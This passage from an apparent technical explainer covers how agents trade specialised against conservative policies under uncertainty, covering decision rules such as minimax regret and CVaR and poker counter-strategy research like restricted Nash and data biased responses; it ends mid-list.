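# Conservative policies under uncertainty: when to hold back specialised behaviour, and how to test for catastrophic failure on unseen mixtures of scenarios

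## Specialised, generalist and conservative policies, and how confidence decides between them

In decision theory and machine learning, a policy is a rule that determines an agent's actions from what it has observed. The agent can be a poker program, a walking robot, or a filter that decides which requests a chatbot will answer. Each run takes place in a scenario, a fixed set of conditions such as a terrain, an opponent or a set of teammates. A policy tuned to a single scenario will usually beat other policies there, but it can fail badly in a different one. An agent often can't be sure which scenario it is in, so its designer has to decide how far it should act on its best guess.

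A specialised policy is tuned to score highly in one scenario or a few. A generalist policy scores acceptably in many scenarios, often below the specialist in each. A conservative policy is chosen to limit the worst loss, whether or not it does well across scenarios. A policy that copes with every scenario also tends to avoid disasters, but a conservative policy need not be a generalist. For example, a chatbot filter that refuses every request never lets a harmful answer through, but it is useless to almost every user. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy of this sort as a yardstick. Its "highly conservative baseline" in a betting game stakes nothing on every turn, and the paper suggests that cautious training is worthwhile only where some other policy can beat that baseline.

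Scenarios can also mix by frequency, as when a delivery robot spends 70% of its days on dry pavement and 30% on ice, or within a single run, as when one street has both dry and icy patches.

### An example with two scenarios

An agent must choose one of four policies without knowing whether it faces scenario A or scenario B. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| Policy | Score in A | Score in B | Worst score | Largest regret |
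|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-specialist | 10 | −100 | −100 | 110 |
| B-specialist | −100 | 10 | −100 | 110 |
| Generalist | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a scenario (10 in both scenarios here) and the policy's score. The generalist also has the highest worst-case score, so a designer who wanted only to limit losses would choose it too. But that result depends on the numbers in this example. If there were also a scenario C in which the generalist scored −40 and refusal still scored 0, the same designer would choose to refuse everything.

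Now suppose the agent has some evidence that it is in A. Its confidence p is the probability it gives to that judgement being right. The expected value of the A-specialist, meaning its average score weighted by probability, is then

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

The generalist gets 6 either way. The two policies have the same average when p = 106/110, or about 96.4%. An agent that is 95% sure of A should therefore run the generalist, which has the higher average (6 against 4.5), even if the agent is not risk-averse.

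The confidence threshold depends on how much the specialist gains over the generalist when the judgement is right and how much it loses when the judgement is wrong, so no single threshold fits every case. Here the specialist scores 4 more than the generalist when the judgement is right and 106 less when it is wrong, which puts the break-even confidence at 106/(106 + 4), or about 96%. If the specialist scored −10 in B instead of −100, the loss would shrink to 16 and the break-even confidence would fall to 16/20, or 80%.

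### Four rules for choosing, and the trouble with each

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, usually aims to maximise expected value. At 98% confidence, that means choosing the A-specialist, whose mean is 7.8, even though two runs in a hundred end at −100. The betting game of Mead and colleagues is a more extreme example. The agent starts with 16 tokens and bets six times, winning each bet with probability 0.8. To maximise its expected total, it should stake everything every time, which leaves it with 1,024 tokens about 26% of the time and nothing otherwise.

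A further objection is that training can favour a policy with the wrong goal when the situations that expose it are rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A policy of going to the corner loses almost nothing on average. They prove that a policy with the wrong goal can count as approximately optimal if the layouts that expose it make up a small enough share of training. In the two-scenario example, if B occurs in 1% of training runs, the A-specialist has the highest average, 8.9, but its average falls to −45 if B makes up half the runs after release.

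Calculating expected value also requires probabilities. An agent with no evidence might give every scenario equal weight, but then its choice depends on how the scenarios are divided. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives a case in which splitting one state into two identical ones reverses the choice. The same happens here if A is divided into 27 trivially different versions and B is left whole, because equal weights then put 27/28 on A, just over the break-even probability. Gustafsson's main result is that no rule can be immune to such splitting and also satisfy four other conditions that seem compulsory, one of which is that a policy at least as good as another in every state and better in one should rank higher.

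Maximin ignores the probabilities and picks the policy with the best worst-case score. In the table, that is the generalist, even at 99.99% confidence. Besides ignoring evidence, maximin cannot choose between policies when one scenario is hopeless. If every policy scores −100 in scenario D, for example, they all have the same worst-case score. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) points out that this also affects training, because an adversary that selects the scenarios can keep presenting the hopeless one, from which the agent learns nothing.

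Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1951, picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Every policy has zero regret in the hopeless scenario D, so D doesn't affect the choice, and the rule again picks the generalist, whose worst-case regret is 4. The rule also does well against failures that are rare in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the minimax-regret optimum stays close to the best achievable score under any shift in how often the known scenarios occur, provided the agent can see which scenario it is in. If it can't, the guarantee loosens by the regret that no single policy can avoid, which is the 4 in the table. In their experiments, regret-based training was more robust than training on randomly drawn mazes, though it did not always find the minimax-regret policy.

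The drawback of regret is that it requires working out the best possible score in every scenario, which Villin and colleagues note becomes demanding as the number of scenarios grows. Measuring against the best score also makes the ranking of policies unstable, an objection that Gustafsson states formally. Suppose a fifth policy scores 9 in A and 4 in B. Its worst regret is 6, so the generalist beats it. Adding a reckless sixth policy that scores 20 in A and −100 in B reverses that ranking, even though nobody would choose the sixth policy. The best score in A is now 20, so the generalist's worst regret rises to 14, while the fifth policy's rises only to 11.

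Maximin and minimax regret also fail to distinguish between policies with the same worst case. A policy scoring 6 in A and 9 in B is better than the generalist, but the two tie under both rules. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) partly fixes this by solving the regret problem repeatedly, each time for the levels that the adversary has not yet sampled. This lowers the worst regret on those levels while keeping the original guarantee.

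Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over a given fraction of the worst runs, so it lies between the overall average and the worst case. At 98% confidence, the worst 10% of the A-specialist's runs consist of the 2% that score −100 and another 8% that score 10. Its CVaR is therefore (−2 + 0.8)/0.1 = −12, compared with 6 for the generalist. If B occurs in a share q of runs and CVaR is taken over the worst share α, the specialist's CVaR is 10 − 110q/α as long as q is no larger than α. With α at 10%, the specialist overtakes the generalist only when q falls below 0.36%, so the break-even confidence is about 99.6%, up from 96.4% under the ordinary mean (α = 1).

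Somebody has to choose α, and the choice matters (at 5% the same specialist scores −34). Researchers' main objection, though, is about learning. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain that the standard training method updates the policy only on the worst share of runs. At a 5% level it discards 95% of the data, including every run in which the agent found something that works. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success" and analyses how it can stop learning. Suppose B occurs in 15% of runs. The A-specialist's worst 10% of runs all score −100, and cutting its failures from 15% to 12% leaves the 10% CVaR at −100, so small improvements give the training process no signal. To address this, Mead and colleagues keep all the runs and cap the high scores, and Luo and Delage add a term that uses every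 run.

CVaR of a whole run is also time-inconsistent, so the plan that looks best at the start may no longer look best halfway through. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proves that no single policy that takes the risk level as an input can be optimal at all levels.

### Mixtures and the average

The A-specialist's average score was a straight line in p, and with any number of scenarios a policy's average is still linear in their proportions. Villin and colleagues write this average as the sum of the policy's scores in each scenario, each multiplied by that scenario's weight. The average cannot be lower than the policy's lowest score in any one scenario, and it equals that score when that scenario has all the weight. The worst mixture for a fixed policy's average is therefore a single scenario. A tester who cares only about the average can score the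 policy in each scenario separately and skip the search over proportions.

A policy's average score on a mixture of scenarios is the average of its scores on each scenario, weighted by how often each occurs. This holds even if the policy adapts during a run, because it still has one average score per scenario. It does not hold when scenarios combine within a run. Ice on a slope is a new scenario, and a policy's scores on flat ice and dry slopes do not determine its score there. Tail measures such as CVaR cannot be averaged this way either.

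A designer who has yet to choose a policy faces a different problem. With only the two specialists available, and no generalist or refusing policy, the designer can score 10 if all runs are A or all are B, but can average no better than −45 on an even split, which is the hardest case. A training process that looks for the mixture on which the agent's best reply scores lowest will therefore often find one that contains both scenarios. This is the idea behind the minimax game over teammates that Villin and colleagues set up.

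### Why the best policy for new conditions may be nobody's specialist

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the possible scenarios but not which one it is in. An agent trained on a few examples usually knows less, because many environments fit what it has seen but differ under conditions it has not seen. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data.

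*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates the consequence with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters to feed them. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map perfectly in the handful of training zoos, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on the map. In new zoos it will sometimes misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking is the better policy, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

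Their formal version is the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that cannot see everything relevant to its decision. In an epistemic POMDP, each run draws one environment from all those consistent with the training data, in proportion to how probable each is, and the agent acts without being told which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues show that if those probabilities are right, a policy's average score across these runs equals its expected score at test time. Generalising well is therefore the same problem as acting well while unsure of the environment, even in a task where the agent sees the full state.

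Two small proofs show how badly specialists can do. In the first, which is the two-scenario example with smaller numbers, two environments are equally likely and the agent has three actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 0 in both. "Switch 1" gives 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and "switch 2" gives the reverse. Each specialist therefore averages −0.5 a step. The best policy without memory is to always stay, even though staying is not the best action in either environment. In the second proof, a policy is optimal in all but a small fraction of the possible environments and still does worse on average than picking actions at random. If that fraction is 1% and the policy gets a reward of 1 elsewhere, this happens when it loses more than 99 a step in the bad environments.

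The restriction to policies without memory matters because an agent that could remember its first reward in the three-action problem might try "switch 1" once, losing 0.5 on average, and then earn 1 on every later step. Ghosh and colleagues tested this sort of adaptation in a guessing game with photographs of clothing. The agent has up to 20 guesses to name the item and loses a point for each wrong answer. A standard algorithm trained on 10,000 images learned to repeat the same label for an image, even when it was wrong. An agent that moved to its next most likely label after each miss performed equally well in training and better on new images. Without memory, the best policy guesses at random, choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, so it guesses labels at 80% and 20% in a ratio of two to one.

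For larger problems the team built LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. After training on 200 levels per game, LEEP beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the maze game, the standard algorithm ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, but LEEP did not. The team calls the method a crude approximation, and four policies can represent only a small part of what the agent might not know.

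A conservative policy is not always the better choice. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents for a two-armed slot machine on data from only one arm, which paid out half the time. A conservative agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always pulled the familiar arm. An agent that maximised its average reward over the possible machines tried the unknown arm briefly, then settled on whichever arm seemed better. It lost a little when the unknown arm was worse and gained a lot when it was better. On 33 standard datasets, their full method performed about as well as leading conservative methods overall, and better on low-quality data. Experimenting worked on the slot machine because the agent had a hundred pulls and each bad one lost little. If one trial in the wrong scenario loses 100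 points, as it does for the A-specialist, the loss is too large to justify experimenting.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

The calculations of expected value and CVaR both use the agent's confidence as if it were accurate. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 98% of the time when its confidence is 98%. Suppose the agent in the example has 98% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. It runs the A-specialist with a calculated expected value of 7.8, but the actual average is −1, which is worse than refusing everything. The worst 10% of its runs average −100, compared with a calculated −12.

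A stated confidence of 98% exceeds the break-even of 96.4% by only 1.6 percentage points, and each point of overconfidence lowers the score by 1.1 points. In 100 test runs, a true 98% produces about 2 mistakes and a true 96.4% about 3.6, a difference that chance can easily hide. Telling them apart fairly reliably takes roughly a thousand runs, which would produce about 20 mistakes in the first case and 36 in the second.

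A confidence estimate based on a thousand runs under familiar conditions may be unreliable under unfamiliar ones, where the agent most needs it. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a test in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the trained agent ran past it to the wall. Two established methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs were no better at deciding when the agent should ask for help than asking at random. A simple threshold on the probability of the agent's preferred action did better, though Plaut describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best. This is limited evidence from one game, but it is reason to doubt a confidence estimate that nobody has tested under changed conditions.

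### Four ways to hold specialisation back

Designers rarely compute a break-even point and switch policies outright. One alternative is to train the specialist against a model in which the opponent or environment behaves as predicted most of the time and in the most harmful way the rest of the time. In the example, the best reply changes from the A-specialist to the generalist once the hostile share exceeds 3.6%. More evidence justifies a smaller share, but the share is hard to choose. Mead and colleagues observe that when an adversary disturbs the environment during training, it is hard to say how risk-averse the resulting policy will be.

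Blending towards a robust mode keeps both behaviours available and shifts weight between them as confidence changes. If the agent chooses a policy at random before each run, using the A-specialist a fraction s of the time, it averages 6 + 4s in A and 6 − 106s in B. To keep the average in B above zero, s must stay below about 5.7%. Blending the actions themselves is riskier, because an agent that makes half a jump over a ditch lands in it. Luo and Delage note that one method of mixing a risk-neutral policy with a cautious one works mainly when the two would act the same way in most situations.

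A designer without a reliable confidence estimate can train the policy on the mixture of scenarios where it performs worst. The resulting worst-case guarantee covers the scenarios in the training set and, as Villin and colleagues show, weakens as new scenarios differ more from those.

An agent can hand over control when its confidence is low. If a human supervisor would score 9 in either scenario and the interruption subtracts 2, the agent should ask for help when its confidence is below (7 + 100)/110, or 97.3%, and it never uses the generalist policy. But supervisors are scarce and slow, and Plaut suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives. A system that relies on handing over therefore still needs a conservative policy for the wait.

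## Poker programs built to beat one opponent and tested on others

The method of training against a partly hostile opponent comes from a poker experiment at the University of Alberta, reported in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007). It is still in use. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) build an agent around the same calculation and let it set how much to specialise during play, under a loss limit.

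In these experiments, each opponent is a scenario. The game is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards, share five public ones and bet fixed amounts over four rounds. Results are measured in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the fixed bet in the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand, while a strong player can hope to win about 50 (Johanson and Bowling, 2009, *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*).

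### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

Game theorists call a policy a strategy, and a policy for beating a particular opponent a counter-strategy. The best response to an opponent is the policy that wins the most from it on average, assuming the opponent doesn't change. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper, which wins one point per round.

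A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium policy is also a maximin policy, because no opponent can push its average winnings below a fixed number called the value of the game. That value is zero in rock-paper-scissors, and also in poker if the players alternate seats. An equilibrium policy is safe but gives up potential winnings. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock. The winnings it gives up can be large in practice. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, note that even experienced human players of complex games often choose actions that are never worth choosing.

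Exploitability measures how far a policy's average payoff falls below the value of the game against the opponent that hurts it most. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays scissors wins every round.

Texas hold'em in this form has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, too many for researchers in 2007 to compute a best response or an equilibrium. Johanson and colleagues grouped similar hands together to make a simplified game with about 6.45 × 10⁹ states. They computed their policies in that game, including the near-equilibrium program CFR5, and then played them in the full game.

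### How the specialists did against other opponents

The team built specialists against seven programs. PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 had together won a computer poker competition in 2006. S1239, S1399 and S2298 were newer near-equilibrium programs. A60 and A80 were failed attempts at exploitative play, and both had large weaknesses.

To model each target, the team typically watched it play five million hands against a trivial opponent that called and raised equally often. They counted how often the target folded, called or raised in each situation of the simplified game, and used those frequencies as the model. In situations they had never observed, the model always called. The specialist was the best response to this model.

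The program built to beat PsOpti4 won 137 millibets per hand from it, and nobody had previously beaten PsOpti4 by more than 75. But this specialist averaged −129 over all eight opponents (the seven targets and CFR5). CFR5 won only 36 from PsOpti4, but it averaged +56 and lost to none of the seven targets.

A60 was a weak program. CFR5 beat it by 93, and the specialist built to beat it won by 2,170, but the other six specialists all lost to it, by between 48 and 557. The A60 specialist lost 701 per hand to A80, nearly as much as if it had folded every hand.

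Even a small change in the opponent reduced a specialist's winnings. The opponents S1239 and S1399 were computed with the same method on the same simplified game, and differed only in how long the computation ran. The specialist built to beat S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the specialist built to beat S1239.

### Restricted Nash response

Suppose a programmer has a model of last year's version of an opponent, and expects the new version to play 75% of hands in the same way. The other 25% could be anything. Johanson and colleagues turn this doubt into a modified game:

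1. The programmer picks a probability p, here 0.75.
2. Before each hand, a hidden random draw decides whether the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand (probability p) or may play as it likes (probability 1 − p). The program never sees the result of the draw.
3. The programmer computes a Nash equilibrium of this modified game. The program's half of that equilibrium is the restricted Nash response.

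When p is 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and when p is 1, it is the best response to the model. For values in between, the program exploits the model's mistakes while limiting its losses in the free hands, where the opponent does as much damage as it can.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the model always plays rock, the restricted response depends on p. When p is below 1/3, the opponent can use its free rounds to restore an even mix of the three moves, so the restricted response is the usual equilibrium. When p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the response is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. On average, this wins 2/3 of a point per round against the model and loses at most 1/3 against any opponent. When p is above 2/3, the response is to always play paper.

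A simpler compromise is to toss a coin before each round to choose between the best response and the equilibrium. If the coin is weighted so that the worst loss is again 1/3, this strategy wins 1/3 of a point from the model, half as much as the restricted response. It still sometimes plays scissors, which loses to rock. The restricted response never plays scissors, and it uses rock to protect itself against an opponent who switches to scissors.

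Johanson and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a restricted Nash response has exploitability ε, then no policy with exploitability of ε or less wins more against the opponent model. In 2004, McCracken and Bowling had proposed looking for such policies, but their method was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors.

The proof is short. Write u(s, m) for the average winnings of the restricted response s against the model m, and v for the value of the game. The opponent can't change what happens in the forced hands, so it uses the free hands to exploit s fully, which holds s to v − ε there. Overall, s earns

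p · u(s, m) + (1 − p)(v − ε).

Now take any other policy r with exploitability of at most ε. No opponent can hold r below v − ε, so against this same opponent r earns at least

p · u(r, m) + (1 − p)(v − ε).

Since s is a best response to this opponent, r cannot earn more than s. The second terms are identical, so u(r, m) cannot exceed u(s, m).

The theorem applies to winnings against the model of the opponent. If the real opponent plays differently, another equally safe policy may win more against it than the restricted response does.

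It also leaves the choice of p open. Johanson and colleagues tried a range of values and plotted each response's winnings from the model against its exploitability. The full best responses were exploitable for thousands of millibets per hand, and giving up a small part of the winnings removed much of that exploitability. Against PsOpti4, lowering p from 1 to 0.99 already made a large difference. For their tournament, they chose p separately for each target so that the response's exploitability was near 100 millibets per hand.

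Each response took less than a day to compute on a single processor. Ponsen and colleagues later produced a version that samples parts of the game instead of working through all of it. This version learned faster than the original in smaller games.

### What the restricted versions gained and gave up

The team then repeated the tournament with the restricted responses. The table gives winnings in millibets per hand, and each average covers all eight opponents. CFR5 averaged 56.

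| Target | Specialist against target | Specialist's average | Restricted response against target | Restricted response's average | CFR5 against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |
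| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

The restricted response to A60 won 582 from it, about a quarter of what the specialist won but six times what CFR5 won. Against targets with smaller weaknesses, the restriction reduced winnings by much less. The heaviest loss by any restricted response was 45, compared with 701 for the specialists. The restricted responses also did better when the opponent changed slightly. The one for S1399 won 105 from S1239, only 6 less than the one designed for S1239.

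The averages can mislead because each includes the policy's own target. The restricted response to A60 has the highest average, 78, but most of that comes from playing A60. Against the other seven opponents it averaged about 7, while CFR5 averaged 51. The restricted response is conservative, since its losses are small, but CFR5 is the better generalist.

The tables can also be used to calculate the confidence at which the specialist and CFR5 break even, although the paper does not do this. Suppose a player thinks the opponent is PsOpti4, and that if it isn't, it is equally likely to be any of the other seven. If the opponent is PsOpti4, the specialist wins 101 more than CFR5. Otherwise, the specialist averages −167 and CFR5 averages 59, a difference of about 225. The two therefore break even when the player's confidence that the opponent is PsOpti4 is 225/(225 + 101), or about 69%.

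For the restricted response, the gain is 49 and the loss is about 22, so the break-even confidence is only 31%. The specialist has a higher expected result than the restricted response only when confidence is above about 80%. A player with all three policies should therefore use CFR5 below 31% confidence, the restricted response between 31% and 80%, and the specialist above 80%.

For A60, the same two thresholds are about 8% and 23%. A60 loses so much to the specialist that a player does better on average using the specialist even when the opponent is probably not A60. But the specialist would lose several hundred millibets per hand against most other opponents, which a designer with a fixed limit on losses might not allow.

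These thresholds assume that a wrong guess leads to an opponent that wasn't designed to exploit the PsOpti4 policies, which is true of all seven other programs. If a wrong guess meant facing an opponent that fully exploited the restricted response, the response would lose about 100, while CFR5 would lose very little (at least within the simplified game). The break-even confidence would rise from 31% to roughly 67%.

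### The two held-out opponents

All the results so far involve programs the team had modelled. For a harder test, the team used BluffBot and Monash, which had finished second and third in one event of the 2006 competition. Other groups had developed both programs, and the team had not used either to train any counter-strategy.

The team assembled one group of four specialists, for PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298, and another of the four restricted responses to the same programs. In each match of 1,000 hands, the UCB1 algorithm chose which of a group's four policies to play. UCB1 favours the policy with the best average result so far, but adds a bonus for policies it has tried less often. Because it chose by results, the player didn't need an explicit estimate of confidence about the opponent's identity.

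The specialists had the highest average against the four programs they had trained on. All of that advantage came from A80, and they did worse than CFR5 against each of the other three. The restricted group won less from A80 but did not lose to any of the four.

Against BluffBot and Monash, the restricted group won more than CFR5, although none of its policies was built to beat either program. The specialists won the least but still beat both opponents. Johanson and colleagues conclude that the restricted responses exploit more general weaknesses. This is plausible because a weakness worth attacking even when the opponent can counter in some hands is less likely to be a quirk of one program.

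Part of the difference may also come from losses made while trying out policies. Johanson and Bowling give a standard deviation of about 6,000 millibets for a single hand. If each of four policies plays 250 hands, each policy's average raw winnings have a standard error of about 380 millibets per hand. UCB1 can detect an advantage as large as the one against A80 fairly quickly, but it will have difficulty distinguishing policies that differ by only 50 millibets per hand. In the meantime it keeps playing the wrong ones, and a wrong specialist loses far more than a wrong restricted response.

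Two opponents are a small sample. Both were also serious competition entries, so the test provides little evidence about unusual or hostile opponents. The same noise affects the comparison. The team played 50 matches against each program, and an average over 50,000 ordinary hands would have a standard error of about 27 millibets. They reduced this error with duplicate matches, in which the players swap seats and replay the same cards.

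More recent work uses more held-out opponents. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network to recognise and exploit opponents in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, and tested it on 12 opponents kept out of training. On average, it won 0.106 big blinds (forced opening bets) per hand more than an equilibrium program. Almost two-thirds of the gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, and without it the average falls to about 0.04. The network did worse than the equilibrium program against four of the 12.

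These held-out opponents were also closer to the training set than BluffBot and Monash had been. Caen and colleagues made both sets by shifting the probabilities of an equilibrium policy, with different random seeds. Their safety test measures losses to the equilibrium program, which were 0.05 big blinds per hand. This test is milder than exploitability because an equilibrium player does not look for weaknesses.

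### Data biased response

Restricted Nash response uses one value of p for the whole game, as if the model were equally reliable everywhere. Johanson and Bowling show how this goes wrong when the model comes from limited data. Their opponent resembled Orange, an aggressive program that had played in a 2007 match against human professionals. Within the simplified game, a perfect counter-strategy could win only 28 millibets per game from this opponent.

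The method had three problems. First, it overfitted. With a million observed games, raising p increased the winnings against the model but eventually reduced the winnings against the real opponent. Second, it needed a lot of data. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable, so an equilibrium policy would have been better on both counts. Third, it depended on whom the opponent had played in the observed games. Games against Probe, a program that never folds, worked well because they forced the opponent into many different situations. Games in which the opponent played itself were useless because they left large parts of the game unobserved, and there the model defaulted to always calling.

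Data biased response gives each decision point its own p, the probability that the opponent in the modified game must follow the model there. Otherwise the opponent chooses freely. The value of p depends on n, the number of times the researchers have seen the opponent act at that point. Where n is zero, the opponent is always free, so the program assumes the worst case and plays as it would in an equilibrium. The method therefore no longer needs the arbitrary assumption about calling.

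Johanson and Bowling compared four rules for turning n into a probability. Each also has a maximum, which a person sets. With the maximum at 1, the rules give these values:

| Observations (n) | One-step | Ten-step | Linear | Curve, n/(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The one-step rule still overfitted. It ignores the model wherever there is no data, so the assumption about calling could not be the only cause. Frequencies based on a handful of observations were also misleading. The other three rules did not overfit, even with the maximum at 1.

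The researchers also tested the linear rule with between 100 and a million observed games. With 100 or 1,000 games, its policies gained very little, but they also became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum was below 1. The rule produced useful policies from games in which the opponent played itself, although games against Probe produced better ones.

The curve rule, n/(s + n), also has a theoretical justification. A Bayesian player starts with a prior belief about how the opponent acts at each decision point and updates it with each observation. The strength of a prior can be measured in imaginary observations, so a prior of strength 1 carries as much weight as one real observation. Johanson and Bowling sketch a proof that the rule produces the policy with the best worst-case average over the set of all priors of strength s or less that treat each decision point separately.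 If the set contained a single prior, the player would maximise expected winnings, and if it contained every possible prior, the result would be a Nash equilibrium.

*Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) gives some evidence from human opponents. It describes a data biased response built from a million play-money games on a website between people and Polaris, the Alberta group's main program. The response treated all of these people as one opponent. Over about 36,000 games on the same website, it won 341 ± 59 millibets per game. Polaris won 120 ± 14, even though it used a more detailed version of the game. Johanson notes that this was not a controlled experiment, because the two programs may have faced different people.

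### What people still have to choose, and what the loss limit covers

In restricted Nash response, a person decides how much exploitability is acceptable and then searches for a p that produces it. Data biased response removes some of this work, but someone still has to choose the maximum and decide how quickly trust should grow with more observations. The ten in the linear rule and the s in the curve rule are chosen by judgement, and neither rule can detect that an opponent has changed since the data was collected. The models also relied on games that revealed both players' cards, even in hands that ended in a fold, when a player in a real match would not see the opponent's cards.

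The limit of about 100 millibets applied only within the simplified game. A real opponent can tell apart hands that the simplified game treats as identical, and can profit from the difference. In 2007 nobody could measure how much an opponent could gain this way, because computing a best response in the full game was infeasible.

Johanson and others later found a way to calculate a program's exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could win from it, in about a day on 72 processors. They measured seven programs from the 2010 competition, most of which aimed to approximate an equilibrium, and found exploitability between 135 and 422 millibets per game. For some programs, further training kept reducing exploitability in the simplified game while slowly raising it in the full one. An opponent would need to know a program's complete policy to win the full amount, so losses in ordinary play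 would probably be smaller.

Match results did little to reveal these weaknesses. Against the top-ranked program of 2010, an entry called Hyperborean lost 3 millibets per game and one called PULPO lost 9, while their exploitabilities were 135 and 399. A tester who looked only at those matches would have rated the two programs almost equally safe.

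## A poker agent that exploits only as far as its evidence and a loss limit allow

Before each match, the Alberta team decided how far to trust its opponent model, and it could measure worst-case losses only in a simplified version of the game. Li and Huang work with games small enough to solve in full. Their agent, CS-RNR ("confidence-scheduled restricted responses"), starts each match with an equilibrium strategy and no data about its opponent. At six points in an 800-hand match, it reconsiders how far to exploit the opponent based on the play it has seen. Before it plays a new strategy, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds a limit the user sets.

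*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives two good reasons not to trust an opponent model built during play. A small sample of hands is very noisy, and opponents change. A player who has seemed timid may turn aggressive, either because the timid play was a trap or because the player has noticed this image and wants to profit from it.

Most of the experiments use Leduc hold'em, the same six-card game as the StratFormer tests. The cards come in three ranks, each player puts in one chip before the deal, and there are two rounds of betting. The game has 288 decision points, where situations the player can't tell apart count as one.

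### How the agent decides that a weakness is real

The agent sorts its opponent's decisions into 12 pools by betting round, the strength of the opponent's hand and whether the opponent faces a raise. If the opponent's card stays hidden, the agent divides the observation among the cards the opponent might have held. It then compares how often the opponent takes each action in each pool with how often an equilibrium player would, which gives 30 frequencies across all the pools.

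An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. An agent that looks after every hand and acts on the first surprising result will almost certainly mistake luck for a weakness if the match is long enough. A confidence sequence instead gives an interval after every hand and limits the chance that any of them ever misses the true frequency. CS-RNR allows a 5% chance of error across the whole match and all 30 frequencies, or about 0.17% for each frequency.

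The intervals have to be wider as a result. Under Li and Huang's formula, the interval after 100 observations extends about 23 percentage points on either side of the observed frequency, compared with about 10 points at most for an ordinary 95% interval.

The agent treats a frequency as a weakness only when the whole interval is more than 10 points away from the equilibrium frequency. Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 10% of the time in some pool and the opponent raises 28% of the time. The bottom of the interval must be above 20%, so it must be within 8 points of the observed frequency, which takes roughly 900 observations. A match of 800 hands supplies only 40 to 155 observations per pool.

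The agent detects larger weaknesses sooner. If an equilibrium player would raise 20% of the time and the opponent has raised in 60 of 100 cases, the interval runs from about 37% to 83%. The agent takes the end nearest the equilibrium, 37%, and concludes that the opponent raises at least 17 percentage points too often. The model then adds 17 points to the equilibrium probability of raising at every decision point in the pool and scales down the probabilities of the other actions.

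Adding the difference is safer than setting every probability in the pool to 37%, because the equilibrium probability of raising varies between situations in the pool. If an equilibrium player would raise half the time in one situation, a model that used 37% there would describe an opponent who raises too rarely, when the agent had observed one who raises too often.

In pools with no confirmed weakness, the model simply plays the equilibrium strategy, so missing data doesn't look like a weakness.

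### How it chooses a strategy

The agent turns its model into a strategy with the restricted response described above, in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free. As in data biased response, this applies separately at each decision point. The agent chooses p from a grid of seven values: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640, it goes through these steps:

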